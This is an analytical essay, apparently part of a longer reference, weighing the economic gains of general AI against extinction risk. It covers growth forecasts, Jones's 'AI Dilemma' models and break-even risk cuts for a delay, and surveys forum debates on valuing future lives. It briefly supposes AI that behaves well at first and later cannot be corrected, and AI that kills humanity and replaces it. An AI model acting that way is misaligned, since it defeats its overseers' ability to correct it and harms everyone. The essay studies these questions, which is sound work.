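The main objection is that the tasks AI can't do will limit overall growth. If software becomes nearly free but nursing doesn't, people won't want unlimited software in place of nurses, and nursing will take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) find that it reduces AI's contribution to growth when the gains stay concentrated in fields such as finance and software.

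The size of the effect depends on how easily people can substitute one task for another. Korinek and colleagues set this elasticity of substitution at 0.5, which makes substitution difficult. With that value, making a share *s* of tasks free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s)² if all the labour and capital previously used for them move to the remaining tasks, and by 1/(1 − s) if none do.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if resources move | Output if they do not |
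|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |

If AI made 30 percent of tasks free over ten years, output could double, which is growth of about 7 percent a year on top of the usual trend. The extra growth would then stop unless automation continued or investment kept adding resources. A bottleneck can therefore allow a burst of very fast growth but rule out decades of it. GATE's standard elasticity is about 0.6, close to Korinek and colleagues' 0.5, so the strength of the bottleneck explains little of the difference between the two models' headline forecasts, and the speed at which automation spreads explains more.

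Acemoglu expects AI to spread slowly because many tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, have no simple measure of success from which AI can learn. AI Frontiers summarises Korinek's reply as saying that difficulty is a matter of degree and that AI will gradually learn to do harder tasks. This reply is more persuasive for office work than for physical work, which also needs robots. Regulation and legal liability may slow adoption even where AI is capable. AI Frontiers reports that Goldman Sachs' economists expect investors to fund whatever proves profitable and rules to adapt. AI may also help firms with the paperwork, but factories and power plants still take years to build.

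These arguments make decades of 30 percent growth hard to defend unless AI can do nearly all work, including physical work. They are weaker against several years of growth at around 10 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites the economists Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about one half if AI can broadly replace human labour.

### What the 2026 data can settle

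US growth picked up before AI could have had much effect on it. Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate* puts sustainable growth at about 1.8 percent a year before the pandemic and 2.4 percent since 2019. Two thirds of the increase came from labour productivity growth, which rose from 1.2 to 1.6 percent a year, and the rest came from faster growth in the labour force. ChatGPT was released in 2022, and Arnon estimates that AI added only 0.01 points to productivity growth in 2025.

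AI investment has grown much faster than any measured benefit. Fortune (2026) reported in March that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $667 billion in 2026, 62 percent more than in 2025. It also reported that Goldman Sachs expected the spending to add very little to GDP growth. The bank has so far found no statistically significant link between AI adoption and broad employment outcomes. The investment is still a small fraction of the $25 trillion that GATE's standard settings called for a year earlier, which counts against that model's early dates.

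The same data are little help in predicting whether growth will be modest or extreme by 2030. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that firms used it for about 10 percent of the work in those tasks. Given the savings they assume, AI would have raised total productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent so far, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Their three scenarios are almost identical up to now and diverge mainly after 2027, so the evidence so far can't favour the sceptics by much, although AI Frontiers judged in May that they were ahead on it.

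### Which uplifts to use

The table converts the forecasts into percentage points of yearly growth above what the economy would have without AI. Where a source gives total growth, the table subtracts a baseline of 2 percent.

| Forecast | Period | Growth uplift (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | 0.1 |
| Arnon | To 2035 | 0.15 |
| Goldman Sachs, increase in GDP forecast | By 2034 | 0.4 |
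| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists' median | 2025–29 | 0.5 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, United States | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists, rapid progress | 2025–29 | 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, productivity with widespread adoption | Ten years | 1.5 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | Mid-2026 to 2030, average | 2 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Mid-2026 to 2030, average | 8 |
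| Potlogea and Ho, with obstacles | When AI has automated 40% of tasks | 10 |
| Explosive growth of 30 percent | Any | 28 |

Productivity forecasts translate directly into GDP only if people work as much as before. If AI pushes many people out of work, GDP rises by less than productivity.

An uplift of 0.5 points is a reasonable low case for general AI, and 2 points fits both the economists' long-run forecast for rapid progress and the substantial scenario. An uplift of 8 points better suits someone who expects AI to take over much of office work within a few years, and it matches the 10 percent growth in Jones's papers. An uplift of 28 points is useful for testing how far the conclusion holds but is a poor central estimate. Estimates of 0.1 or 0.15 points are better guides to what existing AI tools will add.

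### Mistaking a one-off gain for lasting growth

A new technology can make an economy permanently richer without making it grow faster forever. In Arnon's forecast, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, while firms are still adopting it. Once adoption levels off, the lasting contribution is less than 0.04 points. GDP in 2075 is 3.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. If the peak rate continued for the whole 50 years, the gain would be about 10 percent.

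The same mistake can inflate the estimated loss from a delay. Suppose AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent over ten years and add nothing after that, and a ten-year delay postpones the entire gain. GDP falls 1.5 percent behind during the delay and catches up over the following decade, for a total loss of 0.15 years of consumption per person. Assuming instead that the 1.5 percent gap lasts for 30 years after the delay would give a loss of 0.525 years, three and a half times as much.

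Task-based forecasts therefore belong with the catch-up figures, while forecasts of self-sustaining research or reinvestment belong with the lasting-gap figures. Faster research alone does not necessarily raise growth permanently. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a one-time increase in research effort raises the level of technology, but the long-run growth rate returns to its previous value.

### Setting the share forgone

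It would also be a mistake to count growth that narrow AI would supply anyway as a loss from the delay. No one has measured what share of the growth uplift from AI would be lost, and applying the same percentage to every forecast gives odd results. If narrow AI supplied half of the uplift, it would add 0.25 points under a 0.5-point forecast and 4 points under an 8-point forecast, and the latter is far more than any task-based estimate for existing tools.

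It is better to estimate narrow AI's own contribution and subtract it from the total. Estimates for limited AI give a rough range, from about 0.1 percentage points in Acemoglu's calculation to 0.4 in the modest scenario or in the OECD economists' slow-adoption case.

| Uplift from all AI | Lost if narrow AI supplies 0.4 points | Lost if narrow AI supplies 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.1 points (20%) | 0.4 points (80%) |
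| 2 points | 1.6 points (80%) | 1.9 points (95%) |
| 8 points | 7.6 points (95%) | 7.9 points (99%) |

If AI raises growth only modestly, the share of that increase lost by delaying general AI is very uncertain, and one half is a fair middle value. Nearly all of the increase is lost when it is large, and the exact contribution of narrow AI then hardly matters.

The range from 0.1 to 0.4 comes from estimates that include general chatbots as well as specialised tools. Those chatbots can't do most cognitive work, so delaying general AI might leave them in use. A stricter rule that withdrew them would reduce what remains and raise the share forgone.

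Acemoglu gives a reason to think narrow AI might add more than 0.4 points if a delay pushed developers towards it. Electricians, nurses and teachers need reliable information about the problems they face, and Walsh quotes Acemoglu's view that it is "an open question whether we need foundation models", the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, to provide that information. But developers often build specialised tools by adapting general models, so narrow and general AI may be hard to separate. Until someone tests the idea, 0.4 points is a reasonable estimate for a delay that leaves today's chatbots in use, and 0.1 for one that does not.

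## When the gains are very large: allowing for diminishing returns

Adding up lost dollars gives absurd answers when AI might multiply incomes. Suppose general AI would raise growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, and a ten-year delay postpones the whole increase. After 40 years, average consumption is 55 times today's level without the delay and 25 times with it. Over those 40 years, the delay costs each person 292 years of today's consumption, or about $16 million. Dividing 292 by 180, as in the basic calculation, gives a break-even cut in risk of 162 percentage points. Risk can't fall by more than 100 points, so the calculation implies that a ten-year delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it prevented certain death.

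The error is treating a dollar in year 40 as equal to a dollar now. In that year the delay leaves the average person $1.7 million poorer, but that person is very rich either way. If γ is 2, the loss matters about as much as losing $1,300 would to an average American today. Adding up utility instead of dollars shrinks the 40-year loss from 292 years of consumption to 7.

Jones built the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* around this effect. Neither includes a delay, but a small extension to the second would add one.

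### The first model: when to stop

In Jones's model, a hypothetical planner who acts for everyone chooses the number of years, T, to run AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that humanity faces the whole risk for those years immediately and, if it survives, enjoys the higher consumption from then on. The chance of survival is e^(−δT), where δ is the hazard rate, and survivors consume e^(gT) times today's level, where g is the growth rate.

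One more year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption in every later year. It also brings a probability δ of losing all those years, each of which is worth v(c) years of consumption to people who consume c. The planner should therefore keep going until

v(c) = g / δ.

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard rate, the ratio of growth to the hazard rate, g/δ, is 10. A year of life is currently worth 6 years of consumption, and that value rises as people get richer, so the planner runs AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

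| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Yearly utility rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is 67 percent, so expected utility rises only to 6.7.

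If the hazard rate is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts. This holds for every γ, because γ affects how quickly the value of life rises, not its starting value. At 10 percent growth, the planner starts only if the hazard rate is below about 1.7 percent a year. A difference in the hazard rate that no one can currently measure can therefore move a planner with logarithmic utility from 40 years of AI to none.

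Jones also assumes that the economy stops growing once the planner switches AI off. Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* lets ordinary growth of 2 percent continue afterwards, which makes stopping more attractive, and spreads the risk over the years in which AI runs. For a planner with nearly logarithmic utility, together these changes cut the best running time for AI from 37 years to 15.

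### The second model: deploy or never deploy

Jones's second model replaces the hazard rate with a single gamble. If the planner deploys AI, everyone dies at once with probability *p*, and otherwise consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever. If the planner never deploys it, consumption grows at 2 percent forever. Writing U for the total value of the future, deployment is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × U(with AI) is larger than U(without AI). The two are equal at

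risk cutoff = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

U is the sum of everyone's yearly utility, with later years counting for less. Jones's inputs shrink the weight of each successive year by 2 percent, of which 1 point comes from deaths and 1 point from impatience, after allowing for births. When γ is 2, the yearly utility of an average person is 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set at 1. The sum then takes three steps:

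1. If everyone always had the maximum utility of 7, the future would be worth 7/0.02 = 350 years of today's consumption per person.
2. The shortfall from that maximum, 1/c, shrinks as people get richer. At 2 percent growth it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so U(without AI) is 325.
3. At 10 percent growth it adds up to only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so U(with AI) is 341.7.

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. In this model, AI makes people thousands of times richer within a century but raises the value of the future by only about 5 percent, because ordinary growth alone would bring that value to 325 out of a possible 350. Infinite consumption would add the remaining 8.3 and raise the cutoff to 7.1 percent.

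| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The top row approximates logarithmic utility. The cutoff falls steeply from the first row to the second. At γ = 1.5, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for 10 percent growth.

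These cutoffs come from the 2023 working paper. The results in the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), seem to be more cautious. Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), summarise them as 33 percent for logarithmic utility and "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. The working paper's 5 percent cutoff at γ = 2 is therefore more than twice as high as the later figure. According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, Jones's institute at Stanford, Jones considers none of the results predictive or prescriptive.

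### Why longer lives count for so much

Halving mortality raises the cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9 percent to 29 percent, far more than infinite wealth does. For a person who faces a 1 percent chance of death each year and discounts the future by another 1 percent, the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life at today's value. If AI halves the chance of death, the future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25 percent risk of immediate death would bring that back down to 50, so the person should accept any risk below 25 percent, regardless of γ or income.

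Unlike extra income, an extra year of life is worth as much as the year before it, apart from discounting. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. To an individual, dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI. At γ = 2, halving mortality without faster growth would give a cutoff of about 26 percent, so faster growth accounts for only 3 of the 29 percentage points.

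The assumed improvement is enormous, with life expectancy in the model rising from 100 years to 200 starting on the day of deployment. Smaller improvements still matter a good deal. By the same formula, cutting mortality by a tenth would raise the cutoff from 4.9 percent to nearly 10 percent.

Caring more about the distant future lowers the cutoff without health gains but raises it with them. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without health gains, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. With halved mortality, it rises from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent is hard to take seriously because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and a patient planner puts a huge value on the additional people.

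The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that AI capable of doubling lifespans would surely change birth rates too. harsimony compares several ways of valuing population when AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The cutoff is 52 percent if every additional person counts equally, and 8 percent if each adds less value than the last. Jones offers a simpler example without endless population growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who counts everyone equally would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The 25 percent answer for a single person is the safest of these figures to rely on because it doesn't depend on births.

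### From a ban to a delay

Jones acknowledges in the paper's conclusion that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and to apply the cutoff only once the risk has stopped falling. The following calculation extends the second model to such a delay. It is this reference's own extension and not a result of Jones's. (Houlden has added pauses to the first model.)

Let *p* and *p′* be the probabilities of catastrophe with deployment now and after N years (p₀ and p₁ in the basic calculation). Deploying now is worth (1 − p)U, where U is the value of the future with safe AI. Waiting gives people N ordinary years, worth A, and then everything that follows, worth B if they survive deployment. B is already discounted to today. The two options are equal when

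(1 − p)U = A + (1 − p′)B,

which gives

p′ = 1 − [(1 − p)U − A] / B.

The break-even risk reduction is p − p′.

The calculation below uses Jones's inputs with γ = 2, a ten-year delay and a 5 percent risk today. It assumes that narrow AI adds nothing to growth, so the economy grows at 2 percent during the delay and 10 percent afterwards, and that mortality doesn't change. The unit is a year of today's consumption per person.

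1. Deploying now is worth 0.95 × 341.7 = 324.6.
2. The ten ordinary years are worth 55.2. Yearly utility rises slowly over the decade, from 6.0 to 6.2.
3. When the delay ends, people are 22 percent richer than today and growth speeds up. The rest of the future, discounted to today, is worth 281.0.
4. Waiting therefore breaks even when 1 − p′ = (324.6 − 55.2) / 281.0 = 0.959.

So p′ is about 4.1 percent, and the break-even risk reduction is about 0.9 percentage points. Adding up dollars instead gave 162 percentage points for the same delay.

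The required cut in risk is small for two reasons. First, people lose surprisingly little by waiting, even though it leaves them less than half as rich at every later date as they would otherwise have been. If AI were certain to be safe, the loss would be 5.5 years of consumption per person. Second, with a 5 percent risk, the ten years without danger from AI are worth 5 percent of 55.2, or 2.8 years of consumption, which offsets about half the loss.

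Because of those safe years, the break-even depends on the starting risk, whereas in the basic calculation it was L/V at any starting risk. If the starting risk is below 1.6 percent, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely. Above about 9 percent, it is worthwhile even if the risk doesn't fall. Never deploying is better than deploying now at any risk above 4.9 percent, so for anyone who could enforce a ban, a ban is the better option to compare with delay. The delay figures apply to a world where general AI will eventually arrive.

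This calculation values the future more highly than the basic one. It treats a year of life as worth 6 years of consumption instead of 4.5, and it includes people not yet born. Lowering the value of a year of life to 4.5, with everything else unchanged, would raise the break-even from 0.9 to 1.4 points.

### Whether utility has a ceiling

Nearly everything above follows from the assumption that no amount of consumption can push yearly utility past 7. The usual argument for a ceiling is that few people would accept the consequences of not having one. Utility has no ceiling if γ is 1 or less, and then any chance of survival, however slim, justifies gambling on infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also prefer a ceiling in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and they consider a γ of 1.5 realistic based on studies of how people save and work.

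The strength of the argument depends on how close people already are to the ceiling, and γ alone doesn't determine that. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner with γ = 1.5 would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent, even if AI raised growth to 30 percent a year. (One passage mistakenly writes the probability 0.0028 as 0.0028 percent.) At γ = 2, the limit is about 0.001 percent. Both limits are far below Jones's, even though Growiec and Prettner assume growth three times as fast.

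The difference comes mainly from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $24 million for an average American. Replacing that value with Jones's figure of 6 years, while keeping their other inputs, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their figures for γ above 1 are therefore a poor basis for judging a delay. Their logarithmic case implies a more ordinary value of life, about 11 years of consumption, and gives a limit of 45 percent.

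The economist Philip Trammell doubts that a ceiling on utility measured today would hold in a world transformed by AI. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would notice that each additional horse adds less to people's lives, and they might conclude that utility has a limit. They would be right about horses but would have no way to account for antibiotics or recorded music. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes Trammell's conclusion that standard utility functions "arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth" because they leave out new products.

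New products could change the results considerably. If general AI brought goods so novel that the ceiling rose at once from 7 to 8, the cutoff at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9 percent to 17 percent, and the break-even for the ten-year delay would rise from 0.9 to 3.4 points. This illustration is generous, because new goods take time to spread and many would arrive without general AI, so they would not count as a loss from the delay.

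Growth forecasts are little help in choosing how far to raise the ceiling. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of an economy that makes only food and grows at 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows at 1 percent a year. People spend a growing share of their income on music, so measured growth falls towards 1 percent, even though everyone is better off. A forecast of 10 percent growth could therefore mean many new goods or vast quantities of familiar ones, and postponing the new goods would be a much greater loss.

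Another difficulty is that these models use a single number, γ, to represent both how people feel about getting richer over time and how they feel about a gamble with everyone's lives. Growiec and Prettner point out that the two attitudes needn't match, and that more general utility functions could separate them. It also matters whose attitude counts. Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate much more risk than the average person. If so, the decision could follow the top row of the table while most of the public would prefer a lower row.

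### Whether extinction is only a large number of deaths

In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people would disagree and that treating extinction as worse could lower the cutoffs.

There are several reasons to treat extinction as worse. It would prevent all later generations from existing, which the philosopher Derek Parfit considered its main harm. Alexandrie and Eden set out that view in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* before challenging it. Jones's model does count later generations, but discounts them so heavily that everything more than a century away makes up only about 14 percent of the total. Mogensen writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that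 others think humanity itself is worth preserving, in addition to the people in it. Growiec and Prettner argue that natural selection should favour more caution about shared risks than about separate ones, because a population can replace individuals who die but can't recover if everyone dies together.

In the delay calculation, if extinction were twice as bad as Jones assumes, and the additional harm counted equally whenever extinction happened, the break-even for the ten-year delay would fall from 0.9 to 0.4 percentage points. Mogensen notes that some philosophers are unsure whether human extinction would be regrettable at all. They could still count the deaths of people now alive, which make up most of what a delay protects if the planner discounts the future as Jones does.

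### When the catastrophe arrives

In the second model, everyone either dies on the day of deployment or is safe from AI forever. A catastrophe might instead come years later, after people have enjoyed some of the benefits, which would make deploying early less harmful. If the catastrophe struck ten years after deployment in the worked example, the break-even would rise from 0.9 to about 1.3 points.

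The effect is larger with a longer lag. Growiec and Prettner consider AI that behaves well at first but that people can't correct when it later goes wrong, causing extinction after 50 years. With γ at 1.5, their planner accepts a 1.2 percent chance of this, about four times the 0.28 percent limit for an immediate catastrophe. Discounting at 3 percent a year explains nearly all of the difference, since it reduces the weight of anything 50 years away by a factor of 4.5. The same discounting also means that, with logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it was at least 42 years away, a conclusion many people would reject.

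The danger might also keep growing after deployment. In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, the hazard rate rises with consumption, so extinction is eventually certain, and a planner with γ = 1.5 would essentially never deploy AI. Delaying deployment would then only postpone extinction, unless work done during the delay weakened the link between growth and danger. The break-even formula would need a different input here, because a single probability p′ can't describe a risk that keeps accumulating.

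## Counting the deaths that delay fails to prevent

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose general AI would end all those deaths on the day developers deployed it. Each year of delay would then allow 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people. A one-year delay would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it allows if it lowered the probability of extinction by 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points.

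This result doesn't depend on dollar values or a risk aversion coefficient, because it compares lives with lives. The required cut in risk is also far larger than the one for lost output. In the basic calculation, a ten-year delay broke even at a cut of 0.07 points if output caught up. Here a one-year delay would have to cut risk by ten times as much, and a ten-year delay by about 7 points.

A higher starting risk lowers the yearly break-even, because some of the people whom early AI would save from disease would die in the catastrophe instead. The break-even falls from 0.73 percentage points to 0.66 with a 10 percent risk and to 0.37 with a 50 percent risk.

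### When general AI prevents only some deaths

If general AI prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would cost 6 million lives and the break-even would be 0.07 points.

New treatments also need trials, factories and trained staff. Even Amodei, who forecasts that AI could cure most major diseases, allows five to ten years for it. This lag doesn't by itself reduce the number of deaths that a delay causes. If every cure would arrive ten years after deployment, a one-year delay would make each cure a year late and still cause a year's worth of preventable deaths. Because those deaths would happen later, they would count for less if the calculation discounts the future, by about 10 percent over ten years at a rate of 1 percent and by 26 percent at 3 percent. Hospitals and manufacturers could also prepare during the delay. If that made the cures only six months late, the break-even cut in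 risk would halve.

Narrow medical AI would supply some of the cures even if general AI were delayed, though people disagree about how many. Matthew Barnett (2026), a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, defends faster AI development in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. In a comment, Guy Raveh suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, while slowing down large language models. Barnett replied that medical AI alone would not reverse ageing or cure cancer, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. This dependence is a good reason to expect less from narrow AI, but it is also a reason to expect general AI's cures to take time, since they would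 need supporting industries too.

Counting every death equally makes sense if AI ends ageing, since everyone it saves could then expect the same very long life. If AI cures diseases but people still grow old, a typical patient might gain ten years, while a catastrophe would take about 40 from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths would then make the break-even cut in risk a quarter as large.

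| What general AI does | Break-even for a one-year delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ends all deaths at once | 0.73 |
| Prevents a tenth of deaths at once | 0.07 |
| Prevents a tenth, ten years after deployment, discounted at 3 percent | 0.05 |
| The same, with narrow AI supplying half the benefit | 0.03 |
| The same, with 10 years gained per death prevented, against 40 lost in a catastrophe | 0.007 |

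The inputs below the first row are illustrative, but plausible values can lower the figure a hundredfold before any ethical question arises.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in that decade. At today's death rate, the number is closer to 600 million. If we count only people now alive, a one-point cut in extinction risk saves an expected 82 million lives, so Barnett is right to refuse the ten-year delay as long as AI would prevent more than about one in seven of those deaths.

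### The exchange rates people have proposed

Katja Grace suggested in *Winning the power to lose* (2025) that people who want faster AI and people who want slower AI are mostly on the same side, because everyone gains from a good future and from staying alive. Barnett replied in the comments that the two groups often differ in their values too, for example over how bad it would be to delay medicine that could save their ageing parents. Other commenters then gave the cut in risk that they thought would justify one more year of delay.

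| Cut in risk per year of delay (percentage points) | Who proposed it | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logan Riggs | The death rate, rounded up, with everyone alive counted equally |
| 0.7 | Ryan Greenblatt, as a starting point | The death rate |
| 0.1 | Greenblatt, all things considered | Mainly the danger that war or another shock disrupts a careful delay |
| 0.1, possibly 0.02 | Riggs, for someone who cares mostly about young children | The low death rate of children |
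| 0.01 | Oliver Habryka | A guess at what societies would endorse |
| 0.002 | Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost of delay | Mostly the long-run future |

Most of them were discussing existential risk, which covers extinction and also futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the distinction might make a factor of two difference to someone who cares only about people now alive.

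The difference between 1 and 0.7 is only rounding. The further drop to 0.1 or below can reflect greater concern for the young. Children rarely die of disease, so few would die during a year's wait for cures, while a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. Greenblatt guessed that ordinary moral opinion is also near 0.1, because people regard death after a long, healthy life as less bad and care more that their children grow up and that humanity continues for at least several generations. Barnett put ordinary opinion closer to 1.

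Greenblatt's own figure of 0.1 assumes that a government is already delaying AI to make it safe, and that each year there is about a 1 percent chance that a war, a pandemic or some other shock leaves less careful people in charge. If such a shock added ten percentage points to the risk, it would account for the whole 0.1. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, first read the figure as the extinction risk worth accepting to get AI's benefits a year sooner, and objected that no government would knowingly accept it, but agreed that it made sense once Greenblatt had explained the shocks. The break-even calculation holds other dangers constant, so Greenblatt's comparable figure is 0.002.

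Habryka's 0.01 is a claim about what governments would choose. Greenblatt doubted it, pointing out that governments already tolerate large nuclear risks that they could reduce with some sacrifice. People may also judge the same trade differently depending on whether it means speeding AI up or slowing it down.

The 1-point rule concerns the arrival of one technology. A serious objection to making it a permanent policy is that accepting a one-point risk every year would make extinction more likely than not within 70 years. But if the first gamble succeeded and ended most deaths, people would have little reason to gamble again.

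For many readers, a factual disagreement about how much a pause would reduce the risk matters more than any of these values. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk, while Barnett thinks even a long one would barely change it. At the break-even rate of 0.73 percentage points a year, a five-year delay must cut the risk by about 3.7 points. Halving the risk is enough if the starting risk is above 7.3 percent, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations and expects AI to end all deaths immediately.

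Barnett's earlier post *The standard case for delaying AI* uses a different threshold, describing faster development as the pragmatic personal choice for people who put extinction risk below about 15 percent. But the case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not on how high the risk is to begin with. If the risk were 14 percent, a year of work that removed a tenth of it would lower it by 1.4 percentage points, about twice the reduction needed to match the annual death rate.

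### People not yet born

Michael Dickens objected to Riggs's rule that it works only for someone who doesn't care at all about people not yet born, and Riggs agreed. Future generations enter the calculation through one number. Let *k* be the value of all future lives that extinction would prevent, as a multiple of the value of everyone alive today. Extinction is then 1 + k times as bad as the deaths alone. If a delay costs future generations nothing, the yearly figure becomes

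break-even = 0.73 / (1 + k) percentage points.

Someone who values all future generations together as much as the present one has a k of 1 and a break-even of 0.37 points. Break-evens of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.002 points require a k of about 6, 70 and 360, respectively. Greenblatt reached 0.002 differently, by giving a little weight to ordinary moral opinion within a view otherwise focused mostly on the far future. If ordinary moral opinion put the break-even at 0.1 points, giving it 2 percent of the weight would produce 0.002.

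The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for a vastly larger k in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then forgo more than 10 trillion lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay gives up only about a billionth of the total, while extinction gives up all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 1 percent of a billion years, or ten million years of delay. A one-year delay would therefore break even if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

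That conclusion requires several premises. Possible people must count as much as actual ones, and their welfare must add up without limit. Later lives must count about as much as earlier ones. These lives must be worth living, and humanity must otherwise have a good chance of spreading through space. The catastrophe must also end that prospect permanently.

Bostrom's essay considers dropping the first premise, so that only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction mainly deprives each living person of about 40 years of life, and Bostrom regards preventing it as very important but not overwhelmingly so. If technology might let present people live enormously long lives, they have a strong reason to want it soon, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom returned to that case in 2026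 with models of when to deploy AI.

Discounting gives people in the far future little weight. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a million people living 1,500 years from now. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, their combined welfare counts for less than a third of one living person's. If births continued at today's rate of about 130 million a year and each year's births counted 1 percent less than the previous year's, all future people together would count as much as 13 billion living people. That makes k about 1.6 and the break-even 0.28 points.

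Other dangers have a similar effect, because saving humanity from AI is worth less if something else soon destroys it. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this argument in *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, preventing extinction has overwhelming value only if humanity is in a period of high risk that lasts less than 50 centuries, the risk then falls below 1 percent a century, and each century is more valuable than the one before. Thorstad finds the arguments for such a period unconvincing. If humanity instead faced a 20 percent risk every century, it could expect to last about five more centuries. With births at today's rate, k would be about 8 and the break-even 0.08 points, close to the middle of the forum proposals.

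Bostrom later gave a lower estimate, which Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*. On the most conservative assumptions, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is as valuable as saving 100 million lives today, which implies about 10 million billion future lives. A year's delay would still break even if it cut risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point, so removing space settlement from the argument changes little. The discount rate and the level of later risk matter much more.

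### Whether AI would replace the lives it ended

Barnett accepts Bostrom's reasoning for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth nearly lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxy. *The standard case for delaying AI* compares this outcome to one generation replacing another, and argues that people who call it an astronomical loss are favouring the human species over other beings that might matter just as much. On this view, the catastrophe is the death of 8 billion people, which can again be compared with deaths from disease.

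Commenters replied that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that it could as easily be more valuable as less, and that many people who write about these questions expect AIs to be conscious. But this uncertainty is a weak defence when the numbers are as large as Bostrom's. If the AI civilisation were worth 99 percent as much as the human one on average, extinction would still destroy 1 percent of an astronomical total. The break-even cut in risk would rise only a hundredfold, to a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Barnett's reply fully succeeds only if the expected loss is zero or if the reader already rejects such totals.

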